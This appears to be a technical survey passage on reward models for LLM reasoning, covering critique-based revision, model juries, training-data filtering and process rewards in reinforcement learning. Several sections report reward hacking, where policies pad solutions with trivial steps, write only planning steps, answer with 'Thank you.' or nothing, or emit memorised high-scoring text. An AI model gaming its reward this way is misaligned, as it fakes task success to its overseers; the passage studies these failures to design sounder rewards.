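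In JETTS, written critiques did not help with repair, even though they can explain what is wrong with a response. Zhou and colleagues gave the policy a judge's critique and let it revise up to nine times, then had the judge pick the best version. They divided the result by the better of two simpler options, keeping the greedy response or choosing among ten independent responses. A ratio above 1 would mean that the critiques had helped, but the ratios ranged from 0.94 to 0.996 across judges.

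Zhou and colleagues read over 100 of these revisions and found two common faults. Some judges gave wrong solutions high marks for being easy to follow, so the errors were left uncorrected. Others criticized minor style issues in correct solutions, and the unnecessary rewriting sometimes made a right answer wrong.

### Scoring models that already check their work

Long-reasoning models often catch their own mistakes before they answer, so an external scorer may add little. In Singhi and colleagues' experiment with one such model, QwQ-32B, written checks of its finished solutions improved only slightly on voting. QwQ-32B also wrote those checks itself, so they were prone to miss the same mistakes.

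Opinions from other models may be more useful for choosing a solution. *LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) compared several ways of choosing among 12 solutions that Qwen3-235B wrote for each problem. In one, a single model scored the solutions. In another, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Kimi-K2.5 each solved the problem independently, without seeing the 12 solutions, and their most common answer determined the choice.

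| Method | AIME 2024 (%) | MATH-500 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) | GPQA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote among the 12 | 36.7 | 95.2 | 65.4 | 33.3 |
| One model scores the 12 | 30.0 | 93.2 | 62.2 | 26.3 |
| Agreement among four models | 56.7 | 96.6 | 72.6 | 35.9 |
| Coverage of the 12 | 56.7 | 98.6 | 79.1 | 53.0 |

Scoring by one model did worse than a plain vote on all four tests. Agreement among the four models did better than the vote on all four, though the difference on GPQA was not statistically significant. On MATH-500, it matched the best of four trained reward models.

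Part of the advantage comes from the strength of the panel. When the four models answered the AIME 2024 problems directly, their most common answer was right 70% of the time, well above the 56.7% coverage of Qwen3-235B's 12 solutions. The method also takes more compute than Liu suggests. It needs no training or labels, but three more large models have to solve every problem.

The solutions probably didn't use long reasoning either. Qwen3-235B's majority vote was right on only 36.7% of AIME 2024 problems, while the far smaller Qwen3-8B, reasoning at length, averaged 71.1% on the 2024 and 2025 competitions in Liu and colleagues' tests. The experiment therefore supports the idea that independent models provide information that one model's own scores lack, but it gives little evidence of how much they would add for a policy that has already checked its work at length.

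Agreement fails when all the models make the same mistake. Liu models the chance of a unanimous wrong answer from *M* models as:

*s*<sup>*M*</sup> × E[(1 − *p*)<sup>*M*</sup>]

Here *p* is the models' chance of solving a given problem, E is the average over problems, and *s* is the chance that a wrong answer is the most common wrong one for that problem. Suppose four models are each right 60% of the time. If their errors were independent, all four would be wrong on 2.6% of problems. With an error correlation of 0.2, this rises to 8.2%, because the models tend to fail on the same hard problems. If *s* is 0.5, all four give the same wrong answer on about 0.5% of problems.

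The measured rate was zero on AIME 2024, 0.4% on MATH-500 and 3.0% on GPQA. It was 14.3% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options, partly because models that err have few wrong options to choose from and are more likely to pick the same one. On those problems the panel looks most confident even though it is wrong, and adding another model helps only if it doesn't make the same mistake.

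## Filtering and labelling training data

When developers use a reward model to filter or label training data, they usually repeat the process in a loop. They train the policy on the solutions that pass, then use the improved policy to generate the next batch. Unlike selection at inference time, this adds no computation when the model answers a user's question.

Liu and colleagues sort the resulting data by the kind of training it supports. Supervised fine-tuning uses single solutions, preference training uses pairs of better and worse text, and offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored data instead of new attempts at the task, uses scored trajectories.

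### Filtering by known answers

When the correct answers are known, the simplest filter checks the model's answers against them and needs no reward model. In *STaR* (Self-Taught Reasoner), Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) gave GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, a few worked examples and had it write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the right answer, fine-tuned the original model on it, and used the new model to write the next set. They repeated this until accuracy stopped improving. GPT-J reached 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a test with five options per question. The same model trained to answer without reasoning scored 12.5 points lower, and a model 30 times larger scored 73.0%.

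In the basic loop, the model learns nothing from questions it gets wrong. For those questions, Zelikman and colleagues showed the model the right answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to it. They then removed the hint from the training example, as if the model had solved the question unaided.

They also point out that the filter approximates reinforcement learning. For a question *x* with known answer *y*, the model samples reasoning *r* and an answer *ŷ*, and the update follows:

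E[1(*ŷ* = *y*) ∇ log *p*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*)]

The term 1(*ŷ* = *y*) is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so traces with wrong answers contribute nothing. Replacing it with a test such as "the reward model's score is above 0.8" filters traces by their score instead of by whether their answers are right.

STaR relies on the assumption that traces with right answers contain better reasoning. This is plausible on average, but the three-line algebra solution passes the filter, and fine-tuning on it makes both the faulty expansion and the invalid step to 2*x* = 8 more likely. Hints could encourage this kind of error, since a model given the answer 4 can write 2*x* = 8 whatever the previous line is. On a question with five options, a random guess passes one time in five, whatever reasoning accompanies it. *EpiCaR* (2026) adds that such training often harms calibration, meaning that the model's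 confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

### Filtering by a reward model

When filtering training data, a reward model can replace the check on final answers or choose among the solutions that pass it. A process reward model (PRM) trained to detect incorrect steps should remove a solution that reaches the right answer through faulty algebra, but one trained on hard Monte Carlo labels would probably keep it.

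Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *rStar-Math*, compared filters by fine-tuning the same 7-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, on different sets of model-written solutions. Each set had two solutions per problem, all with right answers:

| How the solutions were chosen | MATH (%) | AIME 2024 (%) | OlympiadBench (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 72.4 | 10.0 | 41.0 |
| Highest scores from an ORM | 73.4 | 13.3 | 44.7 |
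| Highest step values in a tree search | 78.4 | 26.7 | 47.1 |

Ranking solutions by an ORM added one point on MATH and one problem out of 30 on AIME. Selecting them by step values did much better, but some of that gain probably comes from having better solutions to choose from and more hard problems. The solutions selected by step values came from a search guided by a reward model, with extra attempts at hard problems, while the other two sets came from ordinary sampling.

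### Pairs that differ in one step

Unlike fine-tuning, preference training shows the policy what to avoid as well as what to write. The usual method is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of responses, with no separate reward model. DPO puts the log-probability ratio that ImplicitPRM uses as a reward into the Bradley–Terry loss.

Preference pairs made of whole solutions work poorly for long reasoning. Suppose the policy writes 2*x* + 6 = 14, then 2*x* = 20, then *x* = 10. Only the second line contains a mistake, but training the policy to reject the whole solution can also make the correct first line less likely.

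Lai, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *Step-DPO*, build each pair in three stages:

1. The policy solves problems with known answers, and the team keeps its wrong solutions.
2. A person or GPT-4 finds the first wrong step in each, here 2*x* = 20. This becomes the rejected step.
3. The policy writes new continuations from the correct steps before it. The team keeps those that reach the right answer and takes the first step of one, here 2*x* = 8, as the preferred step.

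If *c* is the problem plus the shared correct steps, and *s*<sup>+</sup> and *s*<sup>−</sup> are the preferred and rejected steps, the loss is:

*L* = −log σ(β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sup>+</sup> | *c*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*s*<sup>+</sup> | *c*)] − β log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*s*<sup>−</sup> | *c*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*s*<sup>−</sup> | *c*)])

The two models are identical at the start of training, so the loss is log 2, or 0.693. With β = 0.4, the loss falls to 0.454 if training doubles the probability of 2*x* = 8 and halves that of 2*x* = 20. The line 2*x* + 6 = 14 appears only in *c*, so the loss neither rewards nor penalises it.

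Lai and colleagues note that the preferred steps may need a further check by people or GPT-4, because a continuation can reach the right answer from a wrong step. With 5,000 pairs, Step-DPO raised a 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy on MATH from 61.7% to 64.1%, while ordinary DPO raised it to 62.5%. A 7-billion-parameter model improved less, from 54.8% to 55.8% with Step-DPO and 55.0% with ordinary DPO. When GPT-4 rather than the policy wrote the preferred steps, the smaller model reached only 55.1%. Lai and colleagues attribute this to the low probability the policy gives GPT-4's wording, which it has trouble learning to raise.

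A trained PRM can find the mistakes instead, as in the version of Step-DPO in *Continuous-Utility Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). *Full-Step-DPO* (2025) uses a PRM's rewards for every step, not only the first wrong one. Both methods reduce labelling work, but the PRM's errors then carry over into the preference pairs.

### Scored trajectories with tools

Some tasks require a model to use a search engine or calculator several times before it answers. Running these tools during reinforcement learning is slow, so developers may prefer to collect the trajectories in advance. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2025) introduced Step-Wise Reinforcement Learning (SWiRL), which splits a trajectory with *K* actions into *K* training cases. Each case contains everything up to one action, including the earlier tool results.

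During training, the policy writes a new action for each saved context, and a generative reward model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, scores it. The objective is the average score:

*J*(θ) = E[*R*(*a* | *s*)]

Here *s* is a saved context and *a* is the policy's new action. Training doesn't require running the tools, but the contexts all come from the original policy, so they may not cover the situations the improved policy reaches.

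Goldie and colleagues generated 50,000 trajectories from 10,000 HotPotQA questions, each of which requires information from several Wikipedia paragraphs. They compared training on all the trajectories, only those with right final answers, only those in which a judge model found every step reasonable (the step filter), and only those that met both conditions. Reinforcement learning worked best with the step filter alone. Requiring right answers usually gave worse results than not filtering. Supervised fine-tuning did better with both conditions than with the step filter alone, though it still made the base model worse.

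The difference makes sense because fine-tuning copies the stored actions, including harmful bad ones. SWiRL uses the stored text mainly as a starting point, and a failed trajectory can still contain situations that the policy needs to learn to handle. Goldie and colleagues suggest that SWiRL benefits from having both good and bad examples.

With the step filter, Gemma 2 27B's accuracy rose from 65% to 73% on HotPotQA and from 65% to 76% on GSM8K, although it had trained on no math problems. The average share of HotPotQA steps judged reasonable also rose, from 82.5% to 91.0%, but this is weaker evidence because the same judge had filtered the training data and a closely related model had supplied the reward.

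Requiring every step to pass becomes wasteful as trajectories get longer. If each step passes with probability 0.9, only 35% of ten-step trajectories are kept. Liu and colleagues describe WebSTAR, which instead filters individual steps to turn noisy recordings of agents using a computer into fine-tuning data. They also describe CSO, which makes preference pairs from an agent's failures. A PRM picks out steps that may have caused the failure, and the system tries alternatives to them. The system keeps an alternative only if continuing from it confirms that it works better, so a mistake by the PRM tends to waste an attempt instead of producing a bad training pair.

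### A complete loop: rStar-Math

rStar-Math combines fine-tuning, preference pairs and tree search in one loop. Guan and colleagues collected 747,000 mathematics problems with known answers. They used Monte Carlo tree search to solve them, with a policy that writes each step as a short explanation plus Python code. The search discards a step if its code, run together with the code from earlier steps, fails. This catches broken code but not wrong mathematics, since a program that solves 2*x* + 3 = 14 runs perfectly well. It would return 5.5, however, so the second mistake in the algebra example would be harder to make.

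Each completed attempt adds 1 to the total of every step on its path if the answer is right and subtracts 1 if it is wrong. A step's value, *Q*, is its total divided by the number of attempts that pass through it. A step with 12 successes and 4 failures has *Q* = (12 − 4)/16 = 0.5. *Q* is a Monte Carlo label on a different scale and has the same weaknesses.

Guan and colleagues considered these values too imprecise for exact targets but good enough to separate the best steps from the worst. For each step, they took the two highest-value candidates that led to right answers and the two lowest-value candidates that led to wrong answers, all following the same earlier steps. Pairing each high-value step with each low-value one gave four pairs, on which they trained a process preference model (PPM) with the Bradley–Terry loss. To train the policy, they used the two correct solutions to each problem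 with the highest average step values.

They ran the loop four times. The last two columns show accuracy on MATH for the policy alone and for the policy with a search guided by the PPM:

| Round | Training problems solved (%) | Olympiad-level problems solved (%) | Policy alone (%) | With search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 58.8 | – |
| 1 | 60.2 | 21.0 | 69.6 | 75.2 |
| 2 | 66.6 | 56.0 | 73.6 | 86.6 |
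| 3 | 77.9 | 62.2 | 75.8 | 87.0 |
| 4 | 90.3 | 80.6 | 78.4 | 89.4 |

With 64 solutions per problem, the final system reached 90.0% on MATH, matching OpenAI's o1-mini, and 53.3% on AIME 2024. Without search, the policy solved 26.7% of the AIME problems.

Much of the improvement came from the PPM. When Guan and colleagues kept the first-round policy and changed only the PPM, accuracy on MATH rose from 75.2% to 87.0%. Most of that gain came with the second PPM, whose training data had 16 search attempts per problem instead of 8. Training on pairs helped less, since the PPM reached 89.4% with the final policy and a PRM trained to predict the *Q* values directly reached 88.2%.

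The loop also relied heavily on outside help. A 236-billion-parameter model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, wrote the first round's solutions, and every completed attempt in all four rounds was scored against an answer key. When Guan and colleagues checked 20 problems that were still unsolved at the end, they found that the key was wrong on 19. They had given unsolved problems up to 128 extra attempts in the last round, which also raises the chance that some solution uses bad reasoning to reach a wrong answer that matches the key.

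ReST-MCTS*, an earlier system covered in Liu and colleagues' survey, runs a similar loop, using a PRM to guide tree search and fine-tuning the policy on high-value paths. The main difference is that it trains its PRM to predict the tree's values directly. The small gap between the two kinds of scorer in rStar-Math suggests that this choice matters less than the quality of the search data.

### Higher scores can teach less

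Better solutions do not always make better training data. In *The Quality-Utility Paradox*, Qian, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B attempt 100,000 problems and kept one correct solution to each of the roughly 34,000 it solved. For the same problems, they also collected the published solutions, solutions by GPT-5.2, and versions of the small model's solutions that GPT-5.2 repaired. They scored all four sets with a 72-billion-parameter reward model and trained the small model on each set separately.

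They used two training methods, ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and dynamic fine-tuning (DFT), which gives less weight to tokens that the model finds unlikely. Accuracy is the average over five mathematics tests:

| Training solutions | Reward score | Perplexity | Accuracy after SFT (%) | Accuracy after DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by GPT-5.2 | 1.88 | 2.69 | 23.3 | 30.0 |
| Published | 1.78 | 1.89 | 16.7 | 31.3 |
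| Repaired by GPT-5.2 | 1.70 | 1.85 | 19.6 | 34.1 |
| Small model's own | 1.47 | 1.52 | 22.7 | 37.1 |
| Repaired by GPT-5.2 in the small model's style | 1.81 | 1.78 | – | 38.2 |
| Repaired by Qwen 72B in the small model's style | 1.37 | 1.46 | – | 39.1 |

Perplexity measures how unlikely the text is under the small model. A perplexity of 1.52 corresponds to a typical probability of 66% per token, and 2.69 to 37%. Qian and colleagues argue that GPT-5.2's repairs improved the logic but added its own dense notation, which the small model also had to learn. When they asked for the same kind of repair in the small model's style, accuracy rose above the level reached with the unrepaired solutions.

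The result depends partly on the training method. DFT is designed to favour familiar text, and with SFT the solutions written by GPT-5.2 did slightly better than the small model's own. The repaired solutions did worse with both methods, although the gap was only 0.2 points in one of the four DFT settings tested. The team also limited the experiment to problems the small model could already solve, which excludes those where a stronger model's solutions could help most.

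The style-matched repairs by GPT-5.2 scored 1.81, and the model still learned more from them than from its own solutions, so high scores were not harmful in themselves. The reward model does not measure how easily a particular policy can learn from a solution. Qian and colleagues found a similar pattern in three other models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, but whether it holds for larger models or outside mathematics is still unknown.

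### Training a scorer on its own labels

A reward model can also help label its own training data. In SER, a method Liu and colleagues describe, the reward model labels new examples, keeps those it is most confident about, and trains on them. They report that the model can improve over repeated rounds and then improve reinforcement learning. This could work if the confident labels are mostly right and training on them helps the model with similar cases where it is less confident.

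Confident mistakes are harder to remove. Suppose the reward model gives a solution with faulty algebra a score of 0.95, and the threshold for keeping a label is 0.9. The solution enters the training set with a label of 1. Its cross-entropy loss is only 0.05, and training pushes the score higher. If 4% of the labels above the threshold are wrong, a set of 50,000 contains 2,000 errors. Collecting more labels in the same way does not lower the error rate. If the errors follow a pattern, such as accepting any algebra that ends in a whole number, training on them reinforces that pattern.

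Zheng and colleagues list error propagation and the limits of verifiers among the problems that automated labelling must address. Evidence from outside the reward model can interrupt this propagation of errors. rStar-Math uses the answer key as evidence, and CSO uses continued attempts at the task. Liu and colleagues also describe StepORLM, which trains a policy and a generative PRM together on operations research problems and uses a solver to check the outcomes.

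## Answer scores and step scores as rewards in reinforcement learning

For math problems with known answers, an answer check can supply the whole reward in reinforcement learning. Researchers disagree about whether adding scores from an ORM or PRM helps, and the results depend heavily on how the scores enter the calculation.

### The training objective

Liu and colleagues write the quantity that most methods maximise as:

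*J*(θ) = E[Σ<sub>t</sub> *r*<sub>t</sub>] − β KL(π<sub>θ</sub> ‖ π<sub>ref</sub>)

The first term is the average total reward over the policy's responses, where *r*<sub>t</sub> is the reward at token *t*. The second is a penalty for drifting from a reference model, π<sub>ref</sub>, which is usually the policy as it was before training. KL is the average of log [π<sub>θ</sub>(*y*) / π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*)] over the policy's responses *y*. It is zero when the two models give every response the same probability. If the policy's responses are typically 100 times as likely under the policy as under the reference model, KL is about 4.6, and with β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.46.

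An answer check or an ORM gives one reward, at the last token, and every other *r*<sub>t</sub> is zero. A PRM gives a reward at the end of each step. The standard method bases a step's credit on its return, which is the sum of all rewards from that step to the end of the solution.

An ORM adds little when the training problems come with answers. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems. The model scored 30.58% on MATH with only an answer check as the reward and 30.57% with an ORM's score added. They suspect that the ORM only estimates what the check already measures.

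### A GRPO group

An update needs a baseline, because a reward of 1 means little if every attempt gets 1. PPO, an older algorithm, trains a second model to predict the reward. Yang and colleagues note that this model is usually about as large as the policy, which adds a lot of memory and computation. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt and computes each one's advantage from the group:

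*A*<sub>i</sub> = (*r*<sub>i</sub> − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four solutions get rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 1. The mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. If three solutions are right and one is wrong, each right solution has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one has an advantage of −1.73.

For each token, GRPO then maximises:

min[ρ*A*, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)*A*]

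Here ρ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the response. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the expression stops rising once the token is 20% more likely, which limits how much one batch can change the policy.

With an answer check, every token in a response has the same advantage. In the group above, all three lines of the faulty algebra that ends in *x* = 4 would get +1, including 2*x* + 3 = 14. A solution with nine correct steps and an error in the tenth would get −1 on every token.

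If all four rewards are equal, each equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the group affects the policy only through the drift penalty. This becomes more common as training proceeds. In *PAPO*, Tan, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B with answer checks, and the share of responses with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69%. Step scores could supply the missing training signal, because they can differ between two solutions that are both right or both wrong, and between the steps of a single solution.

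### How sums reward padding

The simplest way to use a PRM is to add its step scores to the answer reward. Suppose a solution has three steps, each scored 0.8, so the step scores total 2.4. If the policy appends five trivial steps, each scored 0.95, the total rises to 7.15, although the mathematics is no better. The minimum step score is 0.8 in both cases.

When Gao and colleagues added the PRM's scores to the answer reward, the policy learned to raise its return by adding steps. Solutions grew longer until steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. In one example, the policy wrote plausible headings such as "Establish formula", which scored above 0.9, followed by steps such as "Step nothing", which scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Because the step scores were summed, even the low ones added to the total return, which reached 146.

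Gao and colleagues' labelling method may have made this worse. They used hard Monte Carlo labels, and an empty step after sound work would usually get a label of 1, because it barely affects the chance of success.

One remedy is to average the step scores, and *PRPO* (2026) describes adding this average to the outcome reward as common practice. Averaging limits the total but does not remove the incentive to add trivial steps. In the example above, the average rises from 0.8 to 0.89 because the trivial steps score higher than the real ones. Gao and colleagues tested averaging and a fixed penalty per step on artificially padded solutions. With either method, a solution that repeated its last sentence many times could still score higher than the original.

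### Clipping and differencing

Gao and colleagues proposed two remedies that limit the total. The first, Clip, subtracts a threshold η from each score and replaces any positive result with zero:

*r*′<sub>k</sub> = min(*r*<sub>k</sub> − η, 0)

With η = 0.8, both the real steps and the trivial ones in the example get 0, so padding doesn't increase the reward. A bad step scored 0.3 gets −0.5. Step scores can therefore only lower the policy's reward, and all the positive reward comes from the answer check.

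The other remedy, Delta, rewards each step with its own score minus the next step's score. The second-to-last step keeps its full score, and the last step gets zero because the answer check covers it. For the three original steps, the new rewards are 0, 0.8 and 0. With the five trivial steps added, they are 0, 0, −0.15, 0, 0, 0, 0.95 and 0. Both sets add up to 0.8, the first step's score, because the later scores cancel. The return from any step before the last is that step's own score plus the answer reward. A trivial step with a high score can still have a high return, but it no longer adds to the credit of the steps before it.

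The table shows greedy accuracy on MATH for Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct:

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Before training | 24.90 |
| Answer check | 30.58 |
| Answer check + raw PRM scores, after one of five epochs | 11.16 |
| Answer check + Clip | 30.30 |
| Answer check + Delta | 30.68 |
| Answer check + both | 31.44 |

Raw step scores seriously hurt performance, and Clip and Delta repaired the damage, but the gain over using the answer check alone was much smaller. With both remedies, that gain was 0.86 points for this model and between −0.42 and 0.68 points for the five other Qwen models that Gao and colleagues trained. When they sampled answers instead of always taking the most likely token, the gains ranged from 0.4 to 1.8 points. This is good evidence that Clip and Delta make a PRM safe to add, but much weaker evidence that the PRM improves results enough to justify using it.

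### Crediting only the worst step

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, took the minimum rule, which developers often use to choose among solutions, and applied it to training in a method called PURE. If step *w* has the lowest score in a solution with *n* steps, the return from step *t* is:

*G*<sub>t</sub> = min(*r*<sub>t</sub>, …, *r*<sub>n</sub>) if *t* ≤ *w*, and 0 if *t* > *w*

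For step scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.9, the returns are 0.3, 0.3 and 0. Ordinary summation would give 2.0, 1.2 and 0.9, so the weak middle step would get more credit than the good last one.

PURE implements this by weighting each score before the usual addition:

*r*\*<sub>i</sub> = *r*<sub>i</sub> e<sup>−*r*<sub>i</sub>/*T*</sup> / Σ<sub>j</sub> e<sup>−*r*<sub>j</sub>/*T*</sup>

A small *T* puts nearly all the weight on the lowest score. With the paper's value of 0.1, the three scores become 0.005, 0.297 and 0.002. The result only approximates the minimum, so padding still has a slight effect. In the example, adding five trivial steps raises the total from 0.80 to 0.84, compared with 2.4 to 7.15 under summation.

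Cheng and colleagues trained a PRM on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 problems. When they summed the step scores, training collapsed at its 25th step. By the 80th, the policy averaged around 30% on five mathematics tests, down from 39.5% before training. It had learned to write steps that planned how to approach the problem, because these scored well, and to avoid attempting the solution.

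With the minimum rule, training stayed stable for more than 200 steps. The table gives the average accuracy on the same five tests at the best saved checkpoint:

| Model | Before training (%) | PRM only (%) | Answer checks only (%) | PRM + answer checks on a tenth of problems (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

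A PRM alone roughly matched answer checks, and it reached the same accuracy on MATH-500 in about 30% of the training steps. Combining the two rewards worked best with all three models. The largest gain, 5 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, came almost entirely from the AMC 2023 competition, where accuracy was 82.5% with the combination and 60.0% with answer checks. On the other four tests, the combination averaged 46.0% and answer checks 45.3%. With the other two models, the combination still led by more than 3 points when AMC was excluded, so its benefit doesn't depend on that test alone.

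The minimum rule delayed reward hacking but didn't prevent it. In the Qwen2.5-Math-7B run with only a PRM, the PRM's scores kept rising after step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The policy had begun to answer with irrelevant text such as "Thank you." or with nothing. The PRM scores a step from the text up to that point, so its score could not reflect that no solution would follow. All the runs with only a PRM eventually failed this way. Checking answers on 800 of the 8,000 problems was enough to keep training stable.

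### Rewards for progress

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, question what a step score should measure. They argue that a step deserves credit for how much it changes the chance of reaching the right answer:

progress = (success rate after the step) − (success rate before it)

Suppose a model solves 2(*x* + 3) = 14 in five of eight attempts. With the invented counts from earlier for the faulty solution, the success rate falls from 5/8 to 2/8 after 2*x* + 3 = 14, rises to 8/8 after 2*x* = 8 and stays there, so the rewards are −0.375, +0.75 and 0. A trivial step doesn't change the success rate, so its reward is 0 and padding doesn't help. But the largest reward goes to 2*x* = 8, which doesn't follow from the line before it, because progress measures the change in the success rate and not whether a step is correct. Setlur and colleagues accept this, and argue that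 a policy may need to write repetitive or even incorrect steps on the way to an answer.

The success rate has to come from a different model, called the prover. Measuring progress with the policy's own success rate would only make the update larger, because reinforcement learning already credits each action with its effect on the policy's expected reward.

A very weak prover fails from everywhere and a very strong one succeeds from everywhere, so neither can tell good steps from bad. Setlur and colleagues illustrate the middle ground with provers that take the best of *K* attempts. If the policy succeeds with probability *q*, such a prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*K*</sup>. Suppose a step raises *q* from 0.05 to 0.10:

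| Prover | Success before | Success after | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy itself (*K* = 1) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Best of 4 | 0.19 | 0.34 | 0.16 |
| Best of 64 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The best-of-4 prover gives the clearest signal. A prover can even be weaker than the policy, as long as mostly the same steps help both.

Setlur and colleagues trained a model to predict the prover's progress and added its output to the outcome reward. In tests on Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, accuracy rose by 11% and 15% over the fine-tuned starting models, and both models finished more than 7% ahead of versions trained on outcome rewards alone. They also reached the outcome-only versions' accuracy in about a sixth of the training steps, not counting the continuations needed to train the progress model. The 2-billion-parameter prover worked best for both models.

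The progress rewards also kept the policy's solutions varied. When Setlur and colleagues drew 64 or more samples per problem from the smaller model, training on outcomes alone had made it less likely to find a right answer than before reinforcement learning, while training with progress rewards had made it more likely. They attribute this to outcome rewards penalising every step of a failed solution, whereas progress rewards still encourage the steps that helped.

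These gains are much larger than those Gao and colleagues reported. The models, the PRMs and the baselines all differed, so the comparison doesn't establish that progress is the better reward.

### The case against step scores

DeepSeek-AI tried PRMs while developing DeepSeek-R1 and, as Cheng and colleagues note, classed them as an unsuccessful attempt. It said that steps are hard to define in general reasoning and that intermediate steps are hard to judge, because labels from models were not good enough and labels from people would not scale. It also cited the risk of reward hacking and the resources needed for retraining. It still thought PRMs were useful for reranking answers and guiding search. DeepSeek-AI gave few details of its attempts, so it is unclear whether a rule like PURE's would have changed the result.

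There is also a theoretical argument. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a fixed dataset of *n* solutions, each labelled only with its total reward. They assume that this total is the sum of unknown step rewards, and estimate those step rewards by finding the function whose sums best fit the totals. They then ask how wrong the estimated rewards could be about a new policy's expected total reward. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor, the error is at most:

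*H*<sup>3/2</sup> √(*C* log(|*R*|/δ) / *n*)

Here *H* is the number of steps and |*R*| is the number of candidate reward functions, which must include the true one. Doubling the number of steps multiplies the bound by 2.8, so keeping the bound constant takes eight times as much data. This growth is polynomial, not exponential. Jia and colleagues conclude that learning from outcomes is not fundamentally harder than learning from step rewards, and that any gap in practice probably comes from the algorithms.

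The result depends on coverage, measured by *C*. This is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes a step in a given situation to how often the policy that generated the dataset took it. If *C* is 100 and the new policy takes a step 10% of the time in some situation, the dataset's policy must have taken it at least 0.1% of the time in that situation.

Jia and colleagues stress that this ratio can be exponentially smaller than the same ratio for whole solutions, because many solutions can pass through one situation. This helps in a game where different moves lead to the same position, but much less for a language model, whose situation is usually defined as the prompt plus everything written so far. By the last step, that text identifies the whole solution, so the two ratios are equal. If the new policy is twice as likely to write each of ten steps, *C* is at least 2<sup>10</sup>,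 or 1,024. The standard analysis of learning from step rewards relies on the same *C*, so the comparison between the two kinds of data still holds, but there may be no useful guarantee for either.

The theorem also concerns only the total reward. If the total records whether the final answer is right, the solution with the faulty algebra gets full reward, and no amount of such data would show that its steps are wrong.

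*Is PRM Necessary?* (2025) reports the experiment mentioned earlier, in which Feng and colleagues found that learning to solve problems also made a model better at judging steps. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Base on mathematics problems by reinforcement learning and tracked how well it found errors on ProcessBench. They also prompted models such as DeepSeek-R1 to act as PRMs and compared them with PRMs trained on step labels. If the ability to judge steps emerges this way, developers may not need a separate dataset of step labels. But a policy that can spot an error when asked may still make that error in its own solutions. The finding could also support the use of PRMs, since a policy that judges steps well could supply the step scores.

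### Updating the scorer with the policy

PRIME addresses one of DeepSeek-AI's objections, the resources needed for retraining. It builds on ImplicitPRM, which needs only answer labels. During reinforcement learning, the answer check produces these labels for every new solution, so PRIME can keep updating its PRM on the policy's latest work without step labels. According to Liu and colleagues, PRIME combines the PRM's token-level scores with outcome rewards, which makes training more efficient.

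In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with PRIME averaged 48.9% on the five tests. Their own run with only answer checks averaged 48.3%, and PURE's combination of rewards averaged 53.3%. Another team trained the PRIME model on different data, so its 0.6-point lead over the run with only answer checks is weak evidence about the method.

### Letting step scores count only alongside the outcome

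Several newer designs still base the reward mainly on the answer check and use a process score only where the check doesn't distinguish between solutions. Of these, Tan and colleagues' PAPO has the most detailed comparison. They call their scorer a PRM, but it gives one score to the whole solution. A language model, GPT-OSS-20B, compares the solution with a reference solution and rates its reasoning 0 for a fatal flaw, 0.5 for minor issues and 1 for fully correct work.

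They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 mathematics problems with four different rewards and tested it on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems:

| Reward | Best accuracy (%) | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Process score only | 44.0 | fell to 2.4% |
| Answer check only | 46.3 | fell to 43.0% |
| Answer check × process score | 46.7 | followed the answer check closely |
| PAPO | 51.3 | still improving late in training |

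With only the process score as the reward, accuracy rose normally for 300 steps. Responses then became much longer and scored higher without becoming more accurate. After step 600, accuracy dropped from 29.6% to 2.4% within 100 steps while the process score reached its maximum of 1. By the end, the policy was writing memorised, high-scoring text that had nothing to do with the question. Tan and colleagues think the collapse began when the judge gave some credit to long, wrong solutions. If such a solution scored above its group's average, GRPO gave it a positive advantage, and the policy produced more solutions like it.

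Multiplying the two scores prevents this, because a wrong answer always gets zero. PAPO also ignores the process scores of wrong answers, but it computes two advantages and adds them. One comes from the answer check across the whole group. The other comes from the process score and compares right answers only with each other. Suppose two of four answers are right, with process scores of 1 and 0.5:

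| Solution | Product reward | Advantage from product | Answer advantage | Process advantage | PAPO total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right, sound | 1 | +1.51 | +1 | +1 | +2 |
| Right, minor flaw | 0.5 | +0.30 | +1 | −1 | 0 |
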